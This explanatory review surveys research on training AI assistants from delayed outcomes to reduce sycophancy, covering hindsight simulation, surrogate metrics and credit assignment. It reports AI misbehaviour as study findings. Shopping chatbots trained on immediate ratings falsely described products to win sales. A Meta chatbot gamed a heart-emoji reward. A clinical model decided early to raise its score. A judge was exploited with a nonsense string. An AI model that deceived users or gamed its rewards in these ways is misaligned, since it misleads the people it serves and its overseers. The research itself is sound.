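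These results suggest that a developer can greatly reduce sycophancy without delayed ratings. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the new reward, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. The card also doesn't make clear whether the same grader scored both training and testing. If it did, the model may partly have learned what that grader looks for.

OpenAI also continued to train on users' immediate preferences. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that chooses which of several models answers a question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals including how often users preferred the responses, when they switched models, and whether answers were correct.

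OpenAI's later safety reports focus more on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT or dependence on it. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on conversations chosen to be difficult. The share of replies that complied with the company's policy on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version to 97.6% for the October one. These scores measure a harm related to sycophancy but distinct from it, since an assistant can flatter someone without making them dependent. Users might well give a thumbs-up to replies that encourage emotional reliance.

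OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a harder test, in which a simulated user tries to draw the assistant into a bad reply over a long conversation, and OpenAI checks every reply, not only the last. GPT-5.4 complied with the policy on emotional reliance in 98.5% of its replies, GPT-5.5 in 91.5%, and Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model, in 95.3%, so newer models have not improved steadily. The card has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests of how the model treats users under 18.

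The most direct sycophancy figures for OpenAI's models still seem to be those for GPT-5. Those figures and the newer scores for emotional reliance both come from judgements of replies, so neither measures what later happened to users.

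## Does it help to judge advice by its outcome?

If people misjudge advice because they can't foresee its results, one remedy is to show them the results before they rate it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on chatbots that help people shop. A language model simulates what happens after the conversation, so nobody has to wait for a real outcome or suffer from a bad one.

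### A forecast that the assistant can inflate

Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the guess depends partly on what the assistant has just told them. Liang and colleagues call this judgement the foresight value and contrast it with a hindsight value. In simplified form,

foresight value = Σ P_user(outcome) × U(outcome),

hindsight value = Σ P_sim(outcome) × U(outcome),

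where U is how good an outcome is for the user. P_user is the probability that the user gives the outcome after the conversation, and P_sim is the probability that a separate simulator gives it. The simulator knows what the user decided to do, but the researchers can keep the conversation out of its prompt.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A set with 8K is worth 1 to them, and a set without it is worth −1. The chatbot falsely claims that a cheap set has 8K, and the customer becomes 90% sure of it, so the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A simulator without access to the claim estimates a 10% chance that the set has 8K, so the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A more convincing lie would raise the foresight value towards 1 but wouldn't change the hindsight value, which the chatbot can raise only by getting the customer to buy a different set.

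Liang and colleagues argue that judging advice by simulated outcomes works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot's words can't influence those mistakes. That removes the reward for exaggeration, but the chatbot could still learn to steer people towards whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator overestimated how often quitting a job turns out well, training would favour advice to quit, even if the chatbot gave that advice honestly.

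The simulation also has to run for long enough. If it stops after N steps, the part of the future it leaves out can change the comparison between two replies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the best and worst rewards possible in one step. Suppose each day is worth between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99 per day. Two futures can then differ by up to 100 in total. After a month of simulation, the unseen part could still make a difference of 73, and after a year only 2.5. A short window can make bad advice look good, as it did when Williams and colleagues' simulated users rated harmful suggestions just after enjoying them.

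### From a hidden feature to a rating

In the shopping task, the chatbot has a table of three products with a price and eight features for each. The table lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer, played by the language model Llama-3.1-70B, can't see the features and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. In some versions the customer also wants the lowest price.

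The customer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides whether to buy one of the products. In the hindsight version, a simulator then shows the customer whether the purchase meets the requirement. Ordinary training skips this step, so the customer judges only the conversation. In both versions, the customer then picks the shop with the more satisfactory service, and the researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 such choices.

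Liang and colleagues measured how well customers actually did with a separate score called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. Buying a product that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution.

| Customer's choice | Price | 8K resolution | True utility |
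|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Option B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1, if unspecified counts as a failure |
| Option C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

The chatbot trained on immediate judgements claimed that option B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended option C.

The average results were similar. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on immediate judgements, its satisfaction rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since no choice scores below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight training, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18, which is better than buying nothing but far from the best possible. The pattern was similar when a slightly larger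 model recommended restaurants and online courses.

These figures come from reinforcement learning. A simpler method that learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons did less damage when trained on immediate judgements; its true utility was −0.51. This fits Knox and Stone's finding that their better planner did worse when its reward was flawed.

### What 200 people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate judgements and one trained on judgements made with hindsight. Each person was given one of ten shopping scenarios and could ask about the required feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product,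 which the researchers used to measure regret.

| Measure | Immediate judgements in training | Hindsight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. A company comparing them using immediate ratings, which OpenAI partly relied on for the GPT-4o update, would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Ratings given before the outcome did not correlate significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, but they did for the other chatbot, probably because its customers were reacting to accurate information.

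This is good evidence that hindsight training helped people choose products in these scenarios. But there were few scenarios, and the participants read pre-generated replies. They spent about five minutes on the task, had none of their own money at stake, and were shopping for an assigned requirement. Real buyers might be angrier about spending $1,010 on the wrong television, or might not mind if they had wanted a bigger screen all along.

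The training also relied on a simulated customer, which may not judge as people do. In another study, 30 people compared the two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the result is compatible with a true rate of agreement as low as about 74%.

### A small change in sycophancy

The shopping chatbots mostly learned to misdescribe products, which is deceptive but different from agreeing with a user's opinions. To see whether the training also affected sycophancy, Liang and colleagues gave the models a public test that measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change. Lower scores are better.

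| Version of Llama-3-8B | Sycophancy score | Average accuracy on hallucination tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before shopping training | 0.685 | 0.44 |
| Trained on immediate judgements | 0.700 | 0.43 |
| Trained with hindsight | 0.667 | 0.50 |

Hindsight training lowered the sycophancy score by less than 3% of its starting value, and training on immediate judgements raised it by about 2%. Both changes are in the expected directions, but they are small and the researchers give no margin of error for them. Accuracy improved more on the hallucination tests, which check for made-up claims. The chatbot apparently learned something general about sticking to the facts but little about resisting a user's preferences, perhaps because the shopping task never rewarded it for disagreeing.

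### Was it the outcome or just the facts?

Hindsight training changed what raters knew but barely changed when they gave their ratings. The simulated outcome was available immediately, and the people in the study gave their second rating within minutes of the first. The results therefore support giving raters better information but are not evidence that waiting helps.

In the shopping task, raters could have got the same information without seeing an outcome if they had been shown the product table and asked whether the chatbot had described it correctly. Liang and colleagues didn't include this comparison. If checking the table worked as well as simulating a purchase, developers could train shopping assistants with ordinary fact-checking and reserve hindsight for advice whose results nobody can look up. Asking raters to rate the advice again a week later, with no new information, would isolate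 the effect of time.

The product table also made the outcome easy to simulate, because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with Llama-2-7B, the model being trained, lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, which suggests that a weaker simulator may be good enough for shopping advice. But no table lists what will happen to a particular person who quits their job, and a simulator may predict that little better than the rater can. The chatbots were also small, even for 2025. A stronger assistant might make fewer false claims, but it might also be better at finding flaws in the simulator to exploit.

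Even in the simulated shop, a customer could get bad advice and not learn of it from the outcome. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that only option A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The true utility was 770/950 = 0.81, but the customer had no reason to complain, because the dishwasher had the right racks and they never learned that the cheaper one did too. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, in which the rater learns only about the product they bought. They also tried an "oracle" version that revealed the other products. That is possible in a simulated shop, but the person who quits a job in March will never find out how the year would have gone if they had stayed.

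### When the result depends on luck or opinion

A single outcome can make good advice look bad. Suppose quitting has an 80% chance of leaving a user 2 points better off and a 20% chance of leaving them 3 points worse off. The average benefit is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, so if staying is worth 0, encouraging them to quit is sound advice. But one in five such users will still have good reason to be unhappy in November.

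With enough users, training can average out this kind of luck, though the rewards will be noisier. But users may also blame the assistant too much for bad results, and adding more users won't correct that bias. If unlucky users rated their outcome at −9 instead of −3, the average rating would be −0.2, and training would teach the assistant to advise against a move that usually helps.

A simulator can avoid some of the noise by running the same decision many times or by exposing every option to the same luck. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a method of the second kind for simulated businesses, where an AI agent makes daily decisions whose effects come later. The method restores the business to a particular morning and runs four continuations with the same history and the same future random events, so any difference between them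 comes from the agent's choices.

Averaging doesn't settle disputes about what counts as a good outcome. Suppose an assistant encourages a user to break off contact with a brother. Six months later the user may feel relieved and the brother hurt, but the user's rating records only the relief. The user's standards may also have changed by then, perhaps because of the advice. These problems don't arise when a user wants help choosing a television and has one fixed requirement.

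Outcomes also depend on what people do. Cautious advice that stops someone from making a mistake may leave no outcome to observe. Similarly, participants in the shopping study who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. If a developer collected ratings only from users who acted, the assistant would get too little credit for talking people out of bad plans.

### Asking people again after they have acted

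Real users can sometimes report how advice turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice. It first asks right after a conversation about something like travel, shopping or a job application. When it later detects a related event, such as an email confirming a hotel booking, it asks whether the user would now rate the conversation differently.

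Over two weeks, eight people had 182 recorded conversations with it and gave follow-up ratings for 71. Trust ratings changed significantly (p = 0.045), mostly downwards. Participants said they had changed their minds after checking other sources or looking at their options again, not simply because time had passed. This fits the shopping experiment's finding that new information matters more than the wait.

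The statistical evidence is weak, however. Participants rated six qualities, including accuracy, relevance and usefulness. If none had changed, six independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time. A booking confirmation also arrives before the trip, so the user may not yet know whether the hotel was good. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used the ratings only for measurement, not to train a model.

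### Predicting the later result from early signs

Waiting until November to reward a reply from March would slow training badly. Companies that recommend videos and podcasts have dealt with a similar problem for years. They can reward a recommendation when someone clicks on it, or wait months to see whether that person keeps returning. Many now use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the later result.

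Economists have developed a general version of this method. *The Surrogate Index* (Chetty, Athey and colleagues, 2019) describes how to estimate the long-term effects of policies such as early childhood programmes, which can take decades to affect earnings. To build a surrogate index, researchers use past data to learn how several short-term results together predict the long-term one. They then apply that prediction to the short-term results of a new experiment.

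In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Google researchers Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked for surrogates on a recommendation platform with billions of users, which they wanted people to visit more often. They followed 2 million infrequent visitors, and only 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later. A recommendation system can learn little directly from an event that is so rare and happens so late.

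They therefore tried to predict the change from people's first four weeks of behaviour. Given one person who would become a frequent visitor and one who wouldn't, their model ranked the first higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the most useful signs were the variety of topics that people watched or read about and how soon they returned to the homepage. The researchers added the first to the reward as

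new reward = old reward × e^(5 × change in variety),

where variety is the entropy of a person's topics over two weeks, a number that rises as their attention spreads more evenly over more topics. An item that raised it by 0.02 would earn about 10% more than before. In live experiments, both surrogates led people to visit more often than the existing system did, and the effect of the variety reward grew over time. The live experiments matter more than the predictions, because variety might have been a mere sign of an interested user and done nothing to create one.

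### Sixty days of listening

Spotify has gone further and trained its recommendations on results that took two months to arrive. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a system that scores a new podcast for each user as

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected days of later listening),

counting the days in the two months after the first listen. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity podcast and would then return to it on two days. The same user has a 6% chance of trying a history podcast and would return on nine. The celebrity podcast wins on first listens, but its score is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, compared with 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 for the history podcast.

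Spotify tested the long-term system against one that recommended whatever the user was most likely to try. Among users whose recommendation could depend on which system was used, the long-term system led to 81% more minutes of listening to the recommended show over 60 days, even though fewer people tried the show. In a larger test, Spotify changed one row of recommendations for nine weeks, and total podcast listening in the eighth week was 1.7% higher.

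This is unusually direct evidence that training on a later result can work better than training on an immediate reaction. Spotify had the advantage of a complete record of the result, since the app logs what people play. The company also rewarded listening, which is good for its business and may or may not be good for the listener.

The system had no outcome data for new podcasts, because no listener had a 60-day record. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) solved this by starting with a forecast based on older shows and revising it daily. Suppose listeners return to similar shows on 8 days on average, while the first listeners of a new show are on track for 20. If both figures are equally reliable, the new estimate is 14 days. If the early listening is only a third as reliable, the estimate is 11. The early evidence becomes more reliable each day, so it gradually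 outweighs the original forecast.

In a two-month test, this method led to over 50% more listening over 60 days for each time Spotify displayed a recently released show, compared with the version that waited for full records. In simulations that Zhang and colleagues ran with recorded listening data, a system that used only whether people returned on the second day did badly and did not improve. The revised forecasts did almost as well as knowing the final result in advance, but only because they started from the record of older shows. Without that starting point, they did about as well as waiting for the full results.

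A developer could in principle do the same for the person who quits their job. It could forecast the November rating in March, then revise it when the user mentions an interview in April or an unpaid bill in June. It would first need many similar cases where it already knew the November result.

### When a surrogate misleads

A surrogate is reliable only if the early measurements capture every route by which a change affects the later result. Suppose that in past data, each extra point of satisfaction after a week predicts an extra half point in November. Encouraging a user to quit raises their satisfaction after a week by 1, so the forecast for November is +0.5. But quitting also uses up their savings, which doesn't affect their mood in the first week but lowers their satisfaction by 2 points by November, so the true effect is −1.5.

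*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 specialists from online platforms and universities concluded at a workshop about surrogates, which are short-term measures used to predict long-term outcomes. One common problem is confounding. People with a lot of free time use an app more both this week and next year, so the two are correlated even if a change that raises this week's use has no effect on next year's. The specialists therefore preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to ones learned by observing users. Surrogates can also fail when a company applies them to a new kind of change or starts to optimize for them. For example, a platform that finds a link between use on day seven and use on day sixty could send everyone a notification every seven days. Use on day seven would rise, but it might no longer predict use on day sixty.

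In a few cases the early effect even pointed in the wrong direction.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time on Facebook fell | It was higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook removed some checks on content quality for a random group | Activity was higher after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
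| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | It was above the comparison group after three months |

Most of the specialists thought such reversals were rare, and that published accounts exaggerate them because they make good stories. Microsoft reported that it couldn't find any experiment in which a significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction. But reversals were more common for changes to the quality of content, and sycophancy looks more like a change in quality than a new button. So the evidence that early results are usually a fair guide may be weakest for changes like sycophancy.

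Even without reversals, surrogates lead to some wrong decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compares decisions based on a surrogate with decisions based on two-month results in 200 Netflix experiments. Of the changes that passed on the surrogate, 79% also passed at two months, but 35% of the changes that passed at two months had failed on the surrogate. Sigerson and colleagues cite a more favourable figure from Netflix, that early and late decisions agreed in 95% of experiments. The figures would be consistent if only about one change in ten passed at two months, because the early and late decisions would then agree in rejecting nearly all the others.

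Companies can check a surrogate by running at least a few long experiments, which the specialists considered irreplaceable. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) suggests a different check, in which outsiders ask users in surveys whether they regret their time on a platform. This would help when the company's long-term goal is the problem, since a person can visit a platform every day for years and wish they hadn't.

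### Has anyone trained an assistant on real outcomes?

No developer appears to have published results from training an assistant on what later happened to the people it advised, though companies may be doing this privately. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction but gave no details.

In the closest case, published by Meta as *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for an early reaction that would predict whether people kept using the company's chatbot. They chose the heart emoji, which users had given to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. New users whose share of hearts among their first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it alongside rewards for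 helpfulness and safety.

In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without that reward. It scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and its tone was noticeably more bubbly. When the researchers weighted the heart reward too heavily, the chatbot began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often give a heart as they say goodbye. The platform specialists described this failure. Hearts predicted return visits when chatbots weren't trained to get them, but a chatbot that prompts people for hearts gives them no new reason to come back. The 28% gain is in hearts, which are only the surrogate, so it doesn't show that more users returned, let alone that they were better off.

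Other recent work uses later outcomes without training an assistant on its own users' lives. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* trains an open model with 27 billion parameters on consequences in simulated businesses. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events to AI agents that must commit before they know what will happen. After each simulated day, one version adds a note to the agent's memory comparing its earlier commitments with the results. The agent can use the note the next day, but its weights don't change.

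Collecting enough follow-up ratings may be easier than getting people's permission to follow what they do after a conversation, and then waiting for the outcome. Eight BITE users supplied 71 follow-ups in two weeks. At that rate, about 1,100 people could supply 10,000 in the same time, as many as the comparisons used to train each shopping chatbot. Each follow-up rates one conversation instead of comparing two, but models can be trained on single ratings with methods such as the one Williams and colleagues used. People could report back within weeks on advice about a hotel, but may need most of a year for advice about leaving a job.

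## Why is a late reward hard to learn from?

Suppose a developer does wait until November, and then gives a single accurate score to the whole March conversation about quitting a job. The score doesn't show which of the conversation's ten replies helped or harmed the user. Training therefore needs many more conversations to learn the same thing than it would if each reply had its own accurate score.

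### One score for ten replies

When training rewards a whole conversation, the RLHF update becomes

Δθ ∝ (G − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(replyₜ | conversation so far),

where G is the final score, b is the average score of comparable conversations, and the sum runs over the turns t. The same number, G − b, multiplies every turn's part of the update. Suppose the conversation scores 2 points above average, even though its third reply was flattery that cost it a point. Training makes all ten replies more likely, including the flattery. If the conversation had scored below average, training would have made the nine good replies less likely too.

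In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called learning from a late reward "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may try several wrong approaches to a maths problem before it finds the answer, and training then reinforces the wrong approaches along with the right one.

These errors cancel out over enough conversations, because flattery lowers the average score of the conversations that contain it. Suppose each of the ten turns adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to the final score, and one flattering reply lowers the score by 1. The final score then has a variance of 10. Comparing n conversations that contain the reply with n that don't gives an estimate of its effect with a standard error of

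√(10/n + 10/n).

We need 80 conversations of each kind to reduce this to 0.5, half the size of the effect. If we scored that turn alone, the variance would be 1, and 8 of each kind would be enough.

Turns that don't affect the result add another kind of noise. The assistant might end with "Good luck" or "All the best", and the final score will still make whichever one it wrote more or less likely. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) proves that these pushes average out to zero but make each update noisier. If only a fraction ρ of turns affects the result, perfect turn-by-turn credit improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ. Cutting the share of important turns from one in two to one in fifty therefore makes this factor five times as large. In a simple simulated environment, the formula explained 99.9% of the variation in the measured ratio.

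The proof assumes that unimportant turns have exactly no effect and that the developer can estimate credit perfectly. When most turns matter, a single score can work about as well as turn-by-turn credit and takes fewer resources to use. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) analyses the opposite extreme, in which no action affects anything later. In that case, a longer horizon only adds noise.

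### Discounting and prediction

The simplest remedy is to discount later rewards. Suppose the noise in the example comes from a separate reward at each turn, and the flattery is in the first reply. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the variance of the total falls from 10 to about 4.6. If the harm from the flattery is immediate, 37 conversations of each kind are enough instead of 80.

But if the damage appears only at turn ten, discounting shrinks it from 1 to 0.39. Measuring it with the same relative precision then takes about 246 conversations of each kind, three times as many as without discounting. Discounting therefore assumes that actions have their effects soon, an assumption that fails when an assistant is short-termist.

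In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) describe discounting as a way to reduce noise that also introduces bias. With a discount factor of γ, training largely ignores effects more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away, or ten turns at γ = 0.9. They consider bias the more serious problem because more data averages out noise but doesn't remove bias.

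A second remedy is a value function, a network that learns to predict the final score from the conversation so far. When the only reward comes at the end, the credit for a reply is the change in this prediction:

credit = V(conversation after the turn) − V(conversation before it).

If the prediction falls from 6 to 5 after the flattering reply, that reply gets −1, whatever happens in the other nine turns. With a perfect value function, a developer would again need only 8 conversations of each kind. However, the network has to learn from the same noisy final scores, so the developer needs many of them before its predictions are useful. Errors in its predictions also cause errors in the credit each reply gets. If it has learned that cheerful users tend to give high scores, it will give flattery credit for cheering the user up.

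Schulman and colleagues let the developer choose how far to trust the predictions. Their method adds up the changes in prediction at this turn and all later ones, shrinking each later change by a further factor of λ. The credit depends only on the immediate change when λ = 0, and on the actual result after the reply minus the prediction beforehand when λ = 1. Values in between accept some bias in exchange for less noise. They tested the method on simulated robots learning to walk, where researchers can collect far more attempts than they could outcomes of career advice.

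### Trying the same moment again

A developer can avoid relying on a value function by returning to the same point in a conversation and trying different replies. For example, the assistant could flatter the user at turn three in some continuations and answer candidly in others, and the developer could compare the average final scores. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, describes a similar method for mathematics called VinePPO. It completes a partial solution several times and uses the average score as the value of that point. CollabLLM, a training method for conversational assistants, also scores a reply by simulating what follows it.

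Starting again removes only the noise from earlier turns, so in the example a comparison at turn three would still need 64 continuations of each kind, while one at turn nine would need 16. The number of extra replies also rises quickly. Running four continuations from every turn of a ten-turn conversation takes 220.

The comparison is fair only if both continuations start from the same state. A developer can restore a program to an earlier state, but can't return a real user to the middle of a past conversation. A simulated user makes the comparison possible, though the results depend on how well the simulator predicts people's reactions.

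### Moving the reward to earlier turns

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) replaces a late reward with a series of earlier ones. In its example, someone who repairs and sells watches wants to know whether a particular brand is worth repairing. The seller learns the repair cost quickly but the delivery cost only later. If they can predict the delivery cost, they can count it at the time of the repair and don't have to wait to find out whether the job made a profit.

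RUDDER trains a network on finished episodes to predict, after each step, the episode's total reward. Each step's reward is then the change in that prediction. If the prediction for a conversation is 5 after each of the first two turns and 3 after every later turn, the third turn gets −2. A correction at the end makes up for any remaining error, so the step rewards always add up to the actual total.

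The best behaviour stays the same even if the network divides the reward badly, because each episode keeps the same total. If the division is perfect, each step receives credit for its future effects, so no action changes the rewards a learner can expect later. Myopic training could then learn the right behaviour from delayed outcomes. A poor division would slow far-sighted training and could lead myopic training to learn the wrong behaviour.

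RUDDER finished with higher average scores than a standard method on 29 of 52 Atari video games and lower scores on the other 23. It helped most in games with long delays. Its network can generate misleading rewards and has trouble with very long sequences.

### Credit for turns and credit for words

A ten-turn conversation with 300 tokens in each reply contains 3,000 token choices. Passing a final reward back through all of them is slow, so *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) splits the problem into two levels. A value function first estimates how much each whole reply contributed, so the reward passes back over only ten steps. That estimate then serves as the reward for the tokens within the reply, as the reward model's score does in ordinary RLHF.

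The games used to test ArCHer included Twenty Questions, in which the model had to identify a hidden word from a list of 157 and lost a point for every turn before it did. A standard method, PPO, needed more than 100,000 samples to bring its average score just above −17. ArCHer reached the same level with fewer than 1,000.

Turn-level credit doesn't explain all of this hundredfold gain, because ArCHer also reuses games played by earlier versions of the model, while PPO discards them. The researchers used small models and a simulated opponent, and the game provided a correct answer to check against. ArCHer would still need a trustworthy final score to learn to give good career advice.

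### MICA's mixture of immediate and delayed credit

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, applied turn-level credit to something closer to personal advice. They trained assistants on simulated conversations with people who needed emotional support. A judge model tracked how much cognitive, affective and proactive empathy the user still needed, recorded as three numbers x, y and z. The remaining need was

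φ = √(x² + y² + z²),

and each reply earned the amount by which it reduced φ. If a user starts at (3, 4, 0), the remaining need is 5. A reply that meets the second need in full reduces it to 3 and earns 2 points.

MICA combines this immediate reward with the total of later rewards, discounted by γ = 0.95 per turn. Suppose a question about the user's situation annoys them slightly and earns −0.2, but lets the next reply earn 2. The question's return is −0.2 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.7, so the delayed part of its credit is positive.

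For each opening situation, the assistant holds four conversations. MICA compares the return at each turn with the returns at the same turn number in the other conversations, because returns change systematically as a conversation goes on. It also compares each turn's immediate reward with the immediate rewards from every turn of all four conversations, and gives the two comparisons equal weight. This avoids using a value function or repeated continuations from one point. But by turn three the four users may be in quite different situations, so some differences in credit will reflect the user's state rather than the reply.

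The researchers compared MICA with three other ways to use the same judge's scores. GRPO, which compares replies within a group, added up each conversation's scores and applied the total to every turn. One version of REINFORCE++, a related method, also used the total, while another used only each turn's immediate score. The table shows results on EMPA, a test of emotional support in long simulated conversations.

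| Model | Before training | GRPO, total score | REINFORCE++, total score | REINFORCE++, immediate scores | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Every model did better with immediate scores than with total scores, even though immediate scores leave out a reply's effects on later turns. The noise in a single total apparently hurt learning more than leaving out those effects did. MICA gained another 4.6 to 7.9 points by including delayed credit, but some of that gain may come from scaling the rewards differently.

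Training with two other judge models changed MICA's average EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. However, all the judges could overrate comforting replies. EMPA also closely resembles the training conversations. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, MICA improved the models by only 1.3 to 4.2 points. None of these tests measured whether a real person was better off later. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the frequent feedback MICA needs is hard to get outside a simulation.

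### One reward at the end or one per turn?

A final reward can reflect the real result, but it makes it hard to tell which replies were responsible. Per-turn rewards make learning faster, but someone has to decide which replies deserve them. Experiments with other kinds of agent show how either schedule can go wrong.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical model to ask about simulated patients before choosing an action. Each question subtracted 0.03 points from its score, so a decision worth 0.90 after three questions scored 0.81. When this final score was the only reward, the model often raised its average by deciding too early, sometimes after one question. Deciding early worked for common cases but could miss rare emergencies.

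They then gave the model extra credit in training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient. On the diagnostic task, this improved the original score, which excludes the extra credit, in all three training runs. On a dosing task, the model asked too few questions when the credit was too small and too many when it was too large. The evidence on emergencies is weak because only two of the 60 patients in the diagnostic test set were at high risk.

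An assistant that asks about savings before discussing a resignation would benefit from similar credit. Murphy and Saenz could calculate the value of each question because they had built the simulated patients, but a judge would have to guess the value of a question put to a real user.

Guessing wrong about which turns deserve credit can be worse than giving every turn the same credit. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents to complete tasks such as exchanging an order. They compared a reward for complete success with a graded score for partial success. They also tried concentrating the graded score's credit on turns that visibly made progress, or on random turns.

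| Reward and credit | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.522 |
| Success or failure, same credit for every turn | 0.484 |
| Graded score, same credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| Graded score, credit on turns with visible progress | 0.510 |
| Graded score, credit on random turns | 0.513 |

The agent needed five to eight steps to complete a task, but usually only the final change to the database counted as visible progress. Concentrating credit on that change left the earlier searches that made it possible with too little. The same problem could arise when a user asks about savings and shows pleasure only when the advice arrives.

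These results come from a single training update, so they don't show what would happen over a long run. They don't contradict Pernot and Retault, whose turn-level credit was accurate. Together, the two papers suggest that a developer should assign credit to individual turns only with good evidence about which ones mattered.

The graded score helped largely because it gave different failures different scores, and the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score zero. A score with three levels did almost as well as the full scale. Someone asking users about their jobs in November could therefore gain a lot by offering "partly" as well as "yes" and "no".

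Comparisons between reward schedules can also mislead when other settings differ. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), an agent with sparse rewards succeeded on 68% of tasks, and one with a simple per-turn reward succeeded on 54%. But the first agent's learning rate was three times as high, and the paper attributes 70% of the gap to the learning rate.

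For advice, per-turn scores would usually come from a language model acting as judge. Karpathy warned that models trained against such a judge for long enough almost always learn to exploit its mistakes. In one case, a judge gave full marks to maths answers that ended in the nonsense string "dhdhdhdh". A judge that scores the March replies in March also has no more information about November than a human rater would. Using one makes credit assignment easier, but the advice is again scored before its outcome is known.

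One compromise is to reward each turn for what can be judged immediately and use a later reward for the rest. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) trains sales assistants with fixed per-turn rules for repetition, length and tone, plus a separate reward for the whole session. A developer could similarly check every reply for false claims and score the value of the advice later.

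Per-turn scores can also be assigned after the outcome is known. In November, a judge could read the March conversation alongside the result and decide how much credit each reply deserves. Zhang's survey describes several methods that work this way. But the judge might blame whichever reply looks worst in hindsight, so Zhang treats such credit as a prediction until researchers have changed the reply, rerun the conversation, and compared the result with the prediction.

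### When the result takes months

A long wait creates problems that don't arise in a ten-turn simulation. The assistant will probably have changed by the time the reward arrives. For example, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 by August 2025, so a rating collected that November for advice given in April would have applied to a model that was no longer the default.

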